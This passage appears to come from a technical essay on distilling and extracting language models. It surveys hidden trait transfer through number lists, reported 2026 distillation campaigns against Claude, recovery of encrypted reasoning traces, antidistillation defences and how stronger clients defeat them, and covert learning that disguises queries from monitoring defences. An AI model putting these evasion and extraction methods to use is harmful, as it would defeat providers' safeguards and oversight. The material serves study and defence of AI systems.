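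Another language model, GPT-4o, graded these comparisons and judged the student's chat answers to be about as good as the teacher's. This does not show that the student can do everything GPT-5-Chat can, and the human ratings of 2023 are a reason not to assume that it can.

Hasan measures the remaining difference with a game much like the test for pseudorandom functions. A judge sees answers and guesses whether the teacher or the student wrote them, and its advantage is its accuracy minus one half. Fine-tuning a student from the Qwen family on its teacher's answers raised the average similarity in meaning between the two models' answers from 0.788 to 0.862. The judge's advantage fell from 0.158 to 0.081, so it was still right about 58% of the time. The clues were mostly in style and formatting, in technical questions, and in slightly altered prompts.

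An advantage of 0.081 is small on one prompt, but a judge can combine its verdicts on many. If its errors on different prompts were independent, a majority vote over 101 prompts would identify the teacher about 95% of the time. By cryptographic standards, such a student is easy to distinguish from its teacher, though a customer who asks a few questions a day might never notice the difference.

Text can also transfer traits that no reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. It did occur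 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared error against the teacher, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

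Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So the step never moves the student away from the direction in which the teacher moved, whatever the inputs were, even if they had nothing to do with owls. In a student with other starting weights, the same weight does a different job, and the calculation no longer holds.

A rival company that trains its own base model and fine-tunes it on Claude's answers should therefore learn mainly what the answers visibly contain. Hidden traits are a greater concern when the teacher's developer has published the starting weights, or when a developer distils one of its own models into another.

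### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and only Anthropic and its partners have seen all the evidence it used to name the companies. Anthropic competes with all of these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its February figures add up to the 16 million exchanges in the estimate above. In September, it published new figures for two of the three companies and accused other companies.

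| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
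| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. The letter reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two counts cannot be added.

Other providers have made similar accusations. The Hacker News reported that Google had found and disrupted attempts to use more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning abilities. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models for distillation.

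The totals overstate the number of demonstrations, because not every exchange gives the student an example to imitate. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, far less than an answer of 1,000 tokens, but it applies to something the student has just written, as in on-policy distillation. According to the September report, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, and it saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

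Uren describes resellers that offer Claude in China at 70% to 90% below the official price and make part of their money by selling logs of their users' requests and answers. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such logs. A company that trains on them learns from other people's prompts instead of choosing its own. In learning theory, this is the difference between random examples and membership queries, and some classes of functions can be learned only with membership queries. Fine-tuning does not need specially constructed inputs, and in Hasan's experiments a balanced random selection did about as well as a guided one. Resold logs may therefore work nearly as well as answers to prompts the company chose itself.

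The US government has backed the general accusation. On 8 September, according to Exame, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of systematically mining American models since 2024. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that the accusations were groundless and stigmatising, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports. After Anthropic repeated its accusation against Z.ai in October, Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

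The answers cost little compared with training a leading model. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 output tokens, they would have cost about $7.6 million at Fable's price of $50 per million, and between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the resellers' discounts. Each set of exchanges in the table with a six-figure or seven-figure count would have cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars.

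It is much less clear how much the answers improved the students. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the companies, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the abilities the client wants, the student's architecture and the client's skill in using the data. Anthropic says its own experiments found significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. It also says that a distilled model can become more capable in areas the exchanges barely touch, including biology and cyberattacks. In the experiments of 2023, students improved little outside the tasks in their data, but Anthropic's claim is still plausible if the student learns a general way of reasoning.

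DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February count are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distill R1, but 150 times the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used. This rough comparison with published experiments suggests that even the smallest campaign was large enough to change how a student reasons, though none was large enough to replace the trillions of tokens of text from which a base model learns.

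On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that the company's newest safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. If that estimate is right, a campaign of 151 million exchanges would yield the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million, still more than DeepSeek used to distil R1. To find out what Claude's answers contributed, someone would have to train the same student with and without them and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this for the models they have released.

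## Showing, hiding or altering the reasoning

A reasoning trace can make a function easy to learn even when no efficient client could learn it from the answers alone. Providers have responded by hiding their models' traces, and researchers have proposed ways to alter the visible text so that a student learns less from it.

### A circuit with visible wires

Suppose the provider's function is a circuit of three gates that each take two bits and return one. Gate A reads x₁ and x₂, gate B reads x₃ and x₄, and gate C reads the outputs of A and B and returns the final answer. The client knows this wiring but not what any gate computes. A gate is a table with four rows, one for each pair of input bits, so there are 16 possible gates. In the provider's circuit, A returns 1 if its inputs differ, B returns 1 if its inputs are equal, and C returns 1 if both of its inputs are 1.

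| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C (the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the provider shows every wire, each query reveals one row of each gate's table, and these four queries reveal all twelve rows. No client can do better, because there are 16³ = 2¹² possible circuits and each answer now carries three bits, which makes the counting bound four queries as well.

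If the provider shows only the last column, the client gets one bit per query. This hardly matters for three gates, but a large circuit can compute a pseudorandom function. In such a circuit, 128 gates can ignore their inputs and always return one bit each of a secret key, while the other gates compute the function from the key and the input. A client that sees only the final bit cannot predict new answers noticeably better than guessing. If the provider shows every wire, the client gets the whole key with the first answer.

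In a large circuit, some pairs of bits may rarely reach a particular gate. A client that copies every row it has seen makes a mistake only if a new input uses a row it has not seen. If a row comes up with probability p, the chance that it is missing from m random inputs but used by the next one is p(1 − p)^m, which is at most 1/(em), where e ≈ 2.718. A circuit with s gates has 4s rows, so the copy's average error is at most 4s/(em). For 1,000 gates, 150,000 random inputs are enough to bring the average error below 1%.

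Automata become easier to learn in the same way. L* needed 13 membership queries and two equivalence queries to learn the three-state automaton that counts a's. If the provider also shows the state after each letter, the single string bababa reveals all six transitions. Two more queries, a and aa, show whether the other two states accept. The client needs no equivalence query, because it knows where both letters lead from every state it has seen.

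### Partial views of a program

Dvir, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *Restriction Access*, defined a scale that runs from querying a function to holding its program. The client receives the program with some of its inputs fixed and the rest left free, simplified as far as the fixed values allow. Fixing every input leaves a single value, which is an ordinary query. Fixing none leaves the whole program. For example, with x = 1 and w = 1, the formula

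((x AND y) OR (z AND (w OR y))) AND y

simplifies to (y OR z) AND y. The client sees how y and z interact but not where x and w stood.

Dvir and colleagues study a version of PAC learning in which each example starts from a random input, and every variable stays free with some probability μ. They give an efficient algorithm that learns decision trees for any μ above zero, and another that learns ORs of ANDs if μ is above 0.365. Researchers had sought efficient PAC learners for both classes since 1984 but found none that work from ordinary examples. The earlier decision tree returns x₂ or x₃ depending on x₁ and ignores the other 97 bits. If μ is 10%, all three important variables stay free in about one example in 1,000, and that example shows the whole tree. Larger trees almost never appear whole, so the algorithm has to assemble them from fragments.

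A reasoning trace shows values that the program computes on the way to one answer, whereas a restriction shows the structure of the program for some of its inputs.

### Samples and computation with traces

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models a reasoning system as a function f that reads a string and returns the next token. The system applies f T times, adding each token to the string, and the last token is the answer. The client receives random prompts with either the answer alone or all T tokens, and in both cases it has to predict the answers to new prompts. Because the same f produces every token, a trace of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 labeled examples of f.

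For an alphabet of two tokens, the number of samples needed depends on the VC dimension d of the class containing f, which is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every combination of outputs. Joshi and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the factors for ε and δ, on the order of d log T samples are enough for a client that sees the traces, and on the order of dT are enough for a client that sees only the answers. With m traces, the client has to fit f on mT known strings. With only the answers, it does not know the intermediate strings, and each prompt has up to 2ᵀ possible continuations. The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of strings, which gives the factor of log T with traces and T without them.

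For some classes the factor of T is unavoidable. For any d and T, Joshi and colleagues construct a class for which a client with fewer than dT/2 answers has at least an 80% chance of still being wrong on at least a quarter of new prompts. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then showed that the number of traces needed doesn't have to grow with T. They also showed that the number of bare answers needed can grow at essentially any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class, so a long hidden trace does not guarantee that the answers are hard to learn from. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies a learner that predicts answers one after another, and identifies when seeing the trace stops its mistakes from growing with T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive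 Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) study exactly how many traces are needed.

The difference in computation can be much larger. Suppose the next bit is 1 whenever a weighted sum of the last d bits, plus a constant, is at least zero. Each bit of a trace gives the client a linear inequality in the d + 1 unknowns, and linear programming solves such systems quickly. With only the final answers, on the order of d² samples give the client enough information, however long the trace. But Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can use that information to reach any fixed error below one half if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, which follows from several standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA. Their proof shows that applying the rule repeatedly can imitate any such circuit.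 The result covers clients that see random prompts, but not those that choose their own.

These models simplify language models considerably by assuming that f is deterministic and that the client knows a class containing it. A language model's trace also shows only some of the wires, because it contains the tokens but not the hidden units that produced them.

### What one trace is worth

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a trace adds for a particular class of functions. For a candidate h and the secret function h*, let

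I(h*, h) = −ln Pr[h and h* give the same trace and the same answer].

The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest such value among all candidates whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. One of these bad candidates fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). With N candidates in the class, a client that picks any candidate that fits all its examples therefore has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

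m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

traces. For bare answers, ε takes the place of I(ε). If N is a million, ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the client needs about 1,700 answers. If every bad candidate also differs from the secret in its trace or its answer on at least 39% of inputs, I(ε) is about 0.5 and 34 traces are enough.

If the trace is unrelated to the answer, I(ε) is close to ε and the client gains nothing. If a single trace reveals the whole function, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues computed the value for cases in between. For a small automaton that reads strings of ten letters and shows its states, the formula predicts that a trace is worth about 600 answers, and the gain in their simulations was between 100 and 1,000. For repeated threshold rules with a window of eight bits and 16 steps, it predicts a factor of six, and they measured about five. The value of a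 trace varies greatly even among toy problems, and nobody has computed it for a language model.

They also showed the client only the first few states of the automaton. The gain rose with each extra state but soon began to level off, since the early states had already ruled out most wrong candidates. If language models behave similarly, showing half of a trace gives the client more than half of the benefit of the full trace.

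Traces can also mislead a client. Some function in the client's class may give every answer correctly even though no function in the class can reproduce any of the traces. Choosing the function that best fits the traces then gives no guarantee about the answers, and the client would do better to ignore the traces. A provider that alters its traces is trying to put the client in a similar position.

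### What providers hide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return the full reasoning trace only in encrypted form, as Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The client sends the encrypted trace back with each later request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider having to store it. Panfilov and colleagues still recovered readable traces from all three providers' models. They disclosed the weakness and proposed cryptographic and system-level fixes, but it is unclear which fixes the providers have adopted.

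Anthropic has also removed prefilling from its newer models. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code from Claude Code, its programming assistant, revealed two further defences. The API summarised the reasoning between tool calls and silently added descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions.

Summarizing or encrypting a model's reasoning doesn't affect the steps it writes in its visible answer. A customer needs to see a proof to check it, and can then train a student model on it.

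### Nine defences against a simple client

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared hiding the reasoning steps with altering them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, and the student was an older 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The client sent the teacher 10,000 prompts once each (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended) and fine-tuned the student on the responses. Jiang tested the student on 500 competition mathematics problems, 164 programming tasks and 80 conversations that another language model graded from 1 to 10.

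Only one of the nine defences hurt the student's performance much. When the provider removed the reasoning and returned only the final answer, the student solved 31.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% after training on complete answers. Its programming did not get worse, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning the student needs.

Three of the other defences used a second language model to paraphrase the answers. The student still scored 69.4% in mathematics after the heaviest paraphrasing. The standard error on 500 problems is about two points, so the difference from 67.8% is probably noise. Cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens also had little effect. Jiang also replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. At 30%, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63, while its mathematics and programming scores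 barely changed. A provider using this defence at that rate would also give its customers wrong answers to nearly a third of their queries.

The client in this experiment was as simple as possible, so a defence that failed here should also fail against a more skilful one. Removing the reasoning worked here, but it is less certain to work against a more skilful client. Fine-tuning on bare answers may have taught the student to answer without working through the problem. A better client could let the student write its own reasoning and use the teacher's final answers to decide which attempts to reward.

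### Antidistillation sampling

In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, a subtler way of altering answers. When drawing each token, the provider's system favours those that would harm a student model trained on them, while keeping the text useful to a reader.

The provider cannot see the client's student, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on the tasks that the provider wants to protect, and let p(t) be the probability that the proxy gives to token t. Training on t moves the proxy's weights a small step η in the direction ∇log p(t). This changes the loss by about

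η ∇ℓ · ∇log p(t).

Computing this separately for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. But ∇ℓ · ∇log p(t) is also the rate at which log p(t) changes when the weights move in the direction ∇ℓ. The provider can therefore make two copies of the proxy, one with its weights shifted slightly forwards in that direction and one backwards. Running each copy once and comparing their probabilities gives an estimate for every token.

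The system then raises the scores of the harmful tokens by an amount set by a number λ. Suppose the teacher would write "so" with probability 60% and "thus" with probability 40%, and the method adds 1.1 to the score of "thus". Since e^1.1 is about 3, the odds change from 60:40 to 60:120, and the system writes "thus" two times out of three, which is just as good for the reader. As λ grows, the system increasingly picks tokens that the teacher itself considers unlikely, and the teacher starts to make mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%.

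### The same defence against a better client

That result assumes a client that asks each question once and trains on the raw answers. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with more capable clients. They describe a client by its query budget (how many requests it can send), its data budget (how many different prompts it has) and its interface profile (what the API lets it send and see). Anything the client does on its own computers doesn't count against either budget.

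They used the same 5,231 GSM8K prompts and the same models as Savani and colleagues. The teacher was a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 with 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student had 3 billion each. They tried five values of λ, from 0.0553 to 0.107, for which the teacher still answered at least 70% of the problems correctly.

| Assumed client | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Asks each prompt once and trains on the raw answers | At the larger values of λ, does worse than with no distillation at all |
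| Also deletes repetitive passages | Does better than with no distillation at every value of λ |
| Also sends at least twice as many queries, asking again after wrong answers | At the three smallest values of λ, almost matches a student trained on ordinary answers |
| Can also write the first word of each answer | Gains about five points more and, with a large enough query budget, almost matches that student at every value of λ |

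Deleting the repetitions requires no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, so the original experiment overstated the protection even against the kind of client it was designed to test. Asking again after wrong answers added little without the larger query budget.

Libon and colleagues defend giving the client twice the queries, because honest customers also ask again when an answer is wrong. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, a customer needs at least 1.4 queries per correct answer on average, so degrading the answers to protect the model also justifies extra queries. When they gave the client as many queries as such a customer would need, the student's accuracy recovered almost completely at the larger values of λ.

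The experiment covers one student and one kind of problem, with answers that are easy to check. On open-ended tasks, a client would find it harder to tell which answers to request again. But according to Libon and colleagues, Allouah and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Allouah and colleagues' student gives more weight to the traces expected to improve it most, and several defences protected the teacher much less against this student than against one that weights all traces equally.

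### Useful answers also teach

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) studies in general terms the conflict between protecting a model and serving its customers. The provider of a function f answers each query x with f(x) + e, and chooses the error e. The utility loss is the average distance between the altered answers and the true ones. The strength of a defence is the cost of building a copy from the provider's answers divided by the cost of building one from data collected elsewhere, in the limit as the copy's permitted error shrinks to zero. The paper compares only defences with the same utility loss, because returning pure noise would protect the model completely but make the answers useless to customers.

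Suppose the provider alters f, so that customers receive a function f̃ that differs from f by u on average. If a client's copy differs from f̃ by c on average over the same prompts, it differs from f by at most c + u. So a client that copies f̃ closely gets a function hardly less accurate than the one honest customers receive. To harm the client more than the customers, the provider has to make f̃ harder to learn than f.

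Random errors give little protection, because a client can average them out. Suppose the provider of the linear secret from earlier adds or subtracts 0.5 at random. A customer who asks once is off by 0.5, but a client that averages 10,000 answers at (0, 0) finds b to within about 0.005. If the provider always adds 0.5, averaging doesn't help and the client's value of b stays off by 0.5, but so does every customer's answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that an effective defence must tailor its errors to the queries and to the client's learning method. They design such errors for clients that use polynomial regression, kernel regression or neural networks, and report that the client then needs many more queries or fails altogether. But a provider seldom knows which method a client will use, and Libon and colleagues' results show how much a small change of method can matter. A defence also scores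 well on the measure if it prevents an almost exact copy, but a rival may not need one.

Removing the reasoning avoids part of this problem because many customers need only the result, but those who need the steps lose what they were paying for.

### Answers that are harmless one at a time

The argument above compares the client with a customer who receives the same answers. But a client that uses hundreds of accounts combines answers that no single customer sees together. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to hinder the client without changing the distribution of any customer's answers.

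A sampled answer depends only on the prompt and the random numbers used to draw the tokens. Normally these numbers are fresh for every request. Diao and colleagues instead compute them by applying a keyed pseudorandom function to the topic of the prompt and the number of times the account has already asked about that topic. A customer with one account gets different random numbers each time, so the answers look like independent samples. But if fifty accounts each ask their third question about the same topic, all fifty get the same random numbers.

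In the simplest case, every request has the same prompt. If K accounts send T requests each, the client receives T different answers, K times each, instead of KT different ones. With 50 accounts and 100 requests each, it pays for 5,000 answers and gets only 100 different ones. The usual bounds on how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n independent samples, so the client's bound is about seven times larger than with ordinary sampling.

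Real clients send different prompts, and the same random numbers still produce different solutions to different problems, so the defence works best when the accounts' prompts cover a narrow range of topics. Diao and colleagues tested it with a large Qwen teacher and three students of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The students did substantially worse in mathematics and programming than students trained on ordinary samples. The guarantee for honest users applies to each account separately, so a company whose employees pool answers from separate accounts would also get less variety.

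A client can regain the lost variety by sending more requests through each account. The defence therefore encourages the client to use fewer, busier accounts, which a provider can notice more easily.

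## Recognising a learner by its queries

Some of the learning algorithms in the earlier sections send queries that other clients would rarely send. A client learning a parity function sends inputs with a single bit set to 1. Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for decision trees sends pairs of inputs with the same ending, though two random 100-bit strings agree on their last 90 bits with probability only 2⁻⁹⁰. The attacks on ReLU networks send inputs that are a tiny step apart. A provider that records its clients' queries could look for such patterns and stop serving the clients that produce them.

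*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier defences of this kind. One, PRADA, assumes that honest clients' queries follow a normal distribution, while an attacker mixes natural pictures with synthetic ones that lie unusually close together. PRADA fails against attackers who use only natural pictures. Other researchers have made different assumptions, but a new attack can break any of them.

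### Completeness and soundness

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies observational defences as a class. These defences try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops clients who try to reverse-engineer the model. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since serving everybody is complete and serving nobody is sound.

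In principle, a defence can serve honest clients and still prevent extraction. Suppose honest clients send random samples from some distribution, and the provider refuses anyone whose queries do not look like such samples. If a client can pass only by actually sending random samples, it learns no more than it would from a list of random examples. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the function from random examples, no efficient client can extract the model. The function must be hard to learn on average, not just in the worst case, because the provider wants to protect the particular model it has.

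This argument is useful only for some functions. A pseudorandom function needs no such defence, because it is safe whatever the client asks. A linear function cannot be protected this way, because an honest client learns it from d + 1 ordinary queries. Decision trees lie between these extremes. Clients can learn them from chosen queries, but learning theorists believe this is hard from random examples.

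The weakness is that the provider can check only whether the queries look random. A pseudorandom generator's output passes every efficient test of randomness, even though a short key determines all of it. If a client could disguise useful queries in the same way, the provider would have to answer them.

### Learning parity with noise

Karchmer proves that such clients exist for decision trees if the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem is hard. In LPN, a client sees random n-bit strings, each given with the parity of its bits at the same hidden positions, but each parity is wrong with some probability p.

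If there were no errors, slightly more than n examples would give the client enough linear equations to find the hidden set, but a single wrong equation can spoil the solution. The client could pick n examples and hope they are all correct, but for n = 1,000 and p = 10% the chance of this is about 10⁻⁴⁶. A few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the hidden set, since it agrees with about 90% of the answers and every other set agrees with about half. However, checking every set this way would mean testing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

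LPN resembles learning with errors, but with arithmetic modulo 2 instead of modulo a larger number. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Karchmer's theorem relies on the stronger assumption that LPN is subexponentially hard, which roughly means that, for some constant c between 0 and 1, even 2^(n^c) steps are not enough to solve it. For a constant error rate, the best known algorithms take on the order of 2^(n/log n) steps, which grows faster than 2^(n^c) for every c below 1.

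A client that chooses its inputs can solve the problem easily if the error in each answer is drawn independently. It sets one bit to 1 at a time, sends each of these inputs 25 times, and takes the majority answer. For n = 1,000 and p = 10%, this takes 25,000 queries and has less than a 0.1% chance of any mistake. But anyone who sees the queries and answers can learn the hidden set too.

### Covert learning

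Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, asked whether a client can learn a function through queries without revealing anything useful to an observer. Their main example is a biologist who wants to know which molecules bind to a protein but has to run the experiments in a laboratory where others can watch. They consider the learning private if an efficient program, given only random examples of the function, can produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. Such an observer learns no more from watching the client than from seeing random examples.

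A parity function on four bits shows the idea. Suppose the hidden positions are 1 and 3, and the client wants the answer at 1000, which shows whether position 1 matters. It first asks about three random inputs:

| Random input | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0110 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 |
| 1011 | 0 |

The client secretly picks the first two inputs and adds them modulo 2, which gives 1010. It adds the input it cares about, 1000, to get 0010. It then flips a few random bits, here only the last, and sends 0011. The provider answers 1.

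The parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, so the client can subtract the answers it already has for the two inputs it picked. Those answers add up to 0 modulo 2, so the answer at 1000 is 1 and position 1 is in the hidden set. The flipped bit did not change the result because position 4 is not in the set. A flip at position 1 or 3 would have given the wrong result, so the method keeps flips rare.

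An observer who knew which inputs the client had picked could remove them and see that the client was asking about position 1. To find those inputs from the queries alone, the observer has to solve LPN, because each bit of the string the client added is the parity of a secret selection of earlier bits, with an occasional error from the flips. With four bits the observer can try every selection, but with thousands of bits solving LPN is believed to be infeasible.

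For decision trees, Canetti and Karchmer combine this masking with the Fourier method. The client cannot decode individual answers but can estimate averages over many of them. If the mask flips each bit with probability p, it multiplies the measured coefficient of a parity on b positions by (1 − 2p)^b. At p = 10%, this leaves about 2% of the coefficient for 17 positions and about two parts in ten billion for 100. The method therefore finds only parities on O(log n) positions.

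That is enough to approximate a tree of moderate size. If the client truncates a tree with 1,000 leaves at depth 17, the shorter tree differs from the original on at most 1,000/2¹⁷, or 0.8%, of uniformly random inputs. None of its parities involves more than 17 positions.

### The incompleteness theorem

Covert learning can get past an observational defence that rarely refuses honest clients. Suppose a defence serves at least 99% of clients that send random samples. If it refused a covert learner noticeably more than 1% of the time, it would be an efficient test for telling the learner's queries from random ones, and could be used to solve LPN, which is assumed to be hard. So the defence must serve the covert learner nearly as often as an honest client, and the learner can then reconstruct the tree.

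Karchmer concludes that if LPN is subexponentially hard, no efficient observational defence can be both complete and sound for models that polynomial-size decision trees can compute. This holds even for a basic form of completeness. The attack in his proof requires no knowledge of how the defence operates and no adapting of queries to earlier answers. The theorem covers only efficient defences, because one with unlimited computing power could detect the hidden structure.

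### Queries split among servers

Holmgren and Jawale introduced locally covert learning in 2023. It assumes that several servers compute the same function and do not all share their records, and it does not rely on any problem being computationally hard.

This helps with Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm, for example, because each input in a pair is uniformly random on its own, and only the shared ending reveals that two inputs are a pair. If the two inputs of every pair go to different servers, each server sees only random inputs and learns nothing more, even with unlimited computing power. Holmgren and Jawale extend this to k servers, up to k − 1 of which collude, but the number of queries grows exponentially with k.

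Combining the records from all the servers makes the pairs visible again. A provider that sells the same model through its own API and through cloud platforms therefore has a reason to analyse the traffic from both together.

### From decision trees to language models

Neither the theorem nor the argument it defeats applies directly to a language model. Canetti and Karchmer's result for decision trees assumes that honest inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. Karchmer extends the technique to other distributions in which the bits are independent, but only for functions that depend on a logarithmic number of variables. The tokens in a prompt depend strongly on one another, and nobody has proved that a client could covertly learn a function as complicated as a language model.

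A bigger problem with the argument for monitoring is that it works only if the function is hard to learn from ordinary queries. A student language model can learn a good deal from ordinary prompts, so the client has no need to send strange ones and disguise them.

Such a client usually stands out by the number of answers it collects, but honest customers can also send many requests. A company that handles 10,000 customer-service chats a day through an API sends about 3.7 million requests a year, slightly more than the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February 2026. To tell the two apart, the provider has to look at what the requests have in common and who is sending them.

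Karchmer's theorem does not cover information of that second kind, such as identity documents, payment details and network addresses, which a provider can use to recognise a client whose prompts look ordinary. The theorem does mean that anyone who claims to prove that monitoring queries alone provides security has to explain why the proof would not also work for decision trees.

### Raising the cost of a query

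Dziedzic and colleagues propose making each client solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the client extracts more information, so the provider doesn't have to decide whom to refuse. It uses a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed number of bits. The provider sends a string, and the client looks for an ending that makes the hash start with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, but the provider can check the solution by computing the hash once.

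To set k, the provider estimates how much each answer reveals about its training data. It trains several models on that data and has them vote on the query. The answer reveals little if the models agree and more if they are split. The provider adds up these amounts for each client and compares the total with that of a typical honest user.

In tests with four data sets and eight attacks, the total grew up to seven times faster for attackers than for honest users. Some attackers had to do up to 100 times as much computation, while the computation required of honest users less than doubled. The answers stay exact, which is an advantage over defences that alter them.

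The defence should be weakest against a client whose queries resemble honest ones, because its difficulty depends on how much the client's queries differ from those. The best attack in the paper's survey is of this type. It needs only labels and uses fewer than 10,000 queries, all from the same kind of data as the model's task. The defence also has to identify its users, since it keeps a separate total for each.

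For language models, puzzles would have to be very hard to add much to the price of an answer. Suppose an answer costs five cents, as 1,000 output tokens do at $50 per million, and an hour on one processor core also costs five cents. A 20-second puzzle then adds about 0.6% to the price. Doubling the price would take a puzzle that keeps a core busy for an hour, and few honest customers would accept that if they received one by mistake. The provider would also need a new way to measure what an answer reveals, because training several large language models to vote on prompts would be extremely expensive.

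### What providers look for

The methods that Anthropic described in February 2026 combine evidence from queries with evidence about accounts. In its example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data and complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It has trained classifiers to recognise this kind of traffic, as well as prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data.

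Anthropic relied heavily on evidence about accounts to identify the companies. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and request metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types that fraudulent users had exploited most often.

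Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic also stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which limits attempts to extract reasoning.

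Other providers, including Google, have disclosed less. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and had linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, which include accounts that are busy around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These are reasonable signs, but an honest company that runs automated software overnight could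 show some of them.

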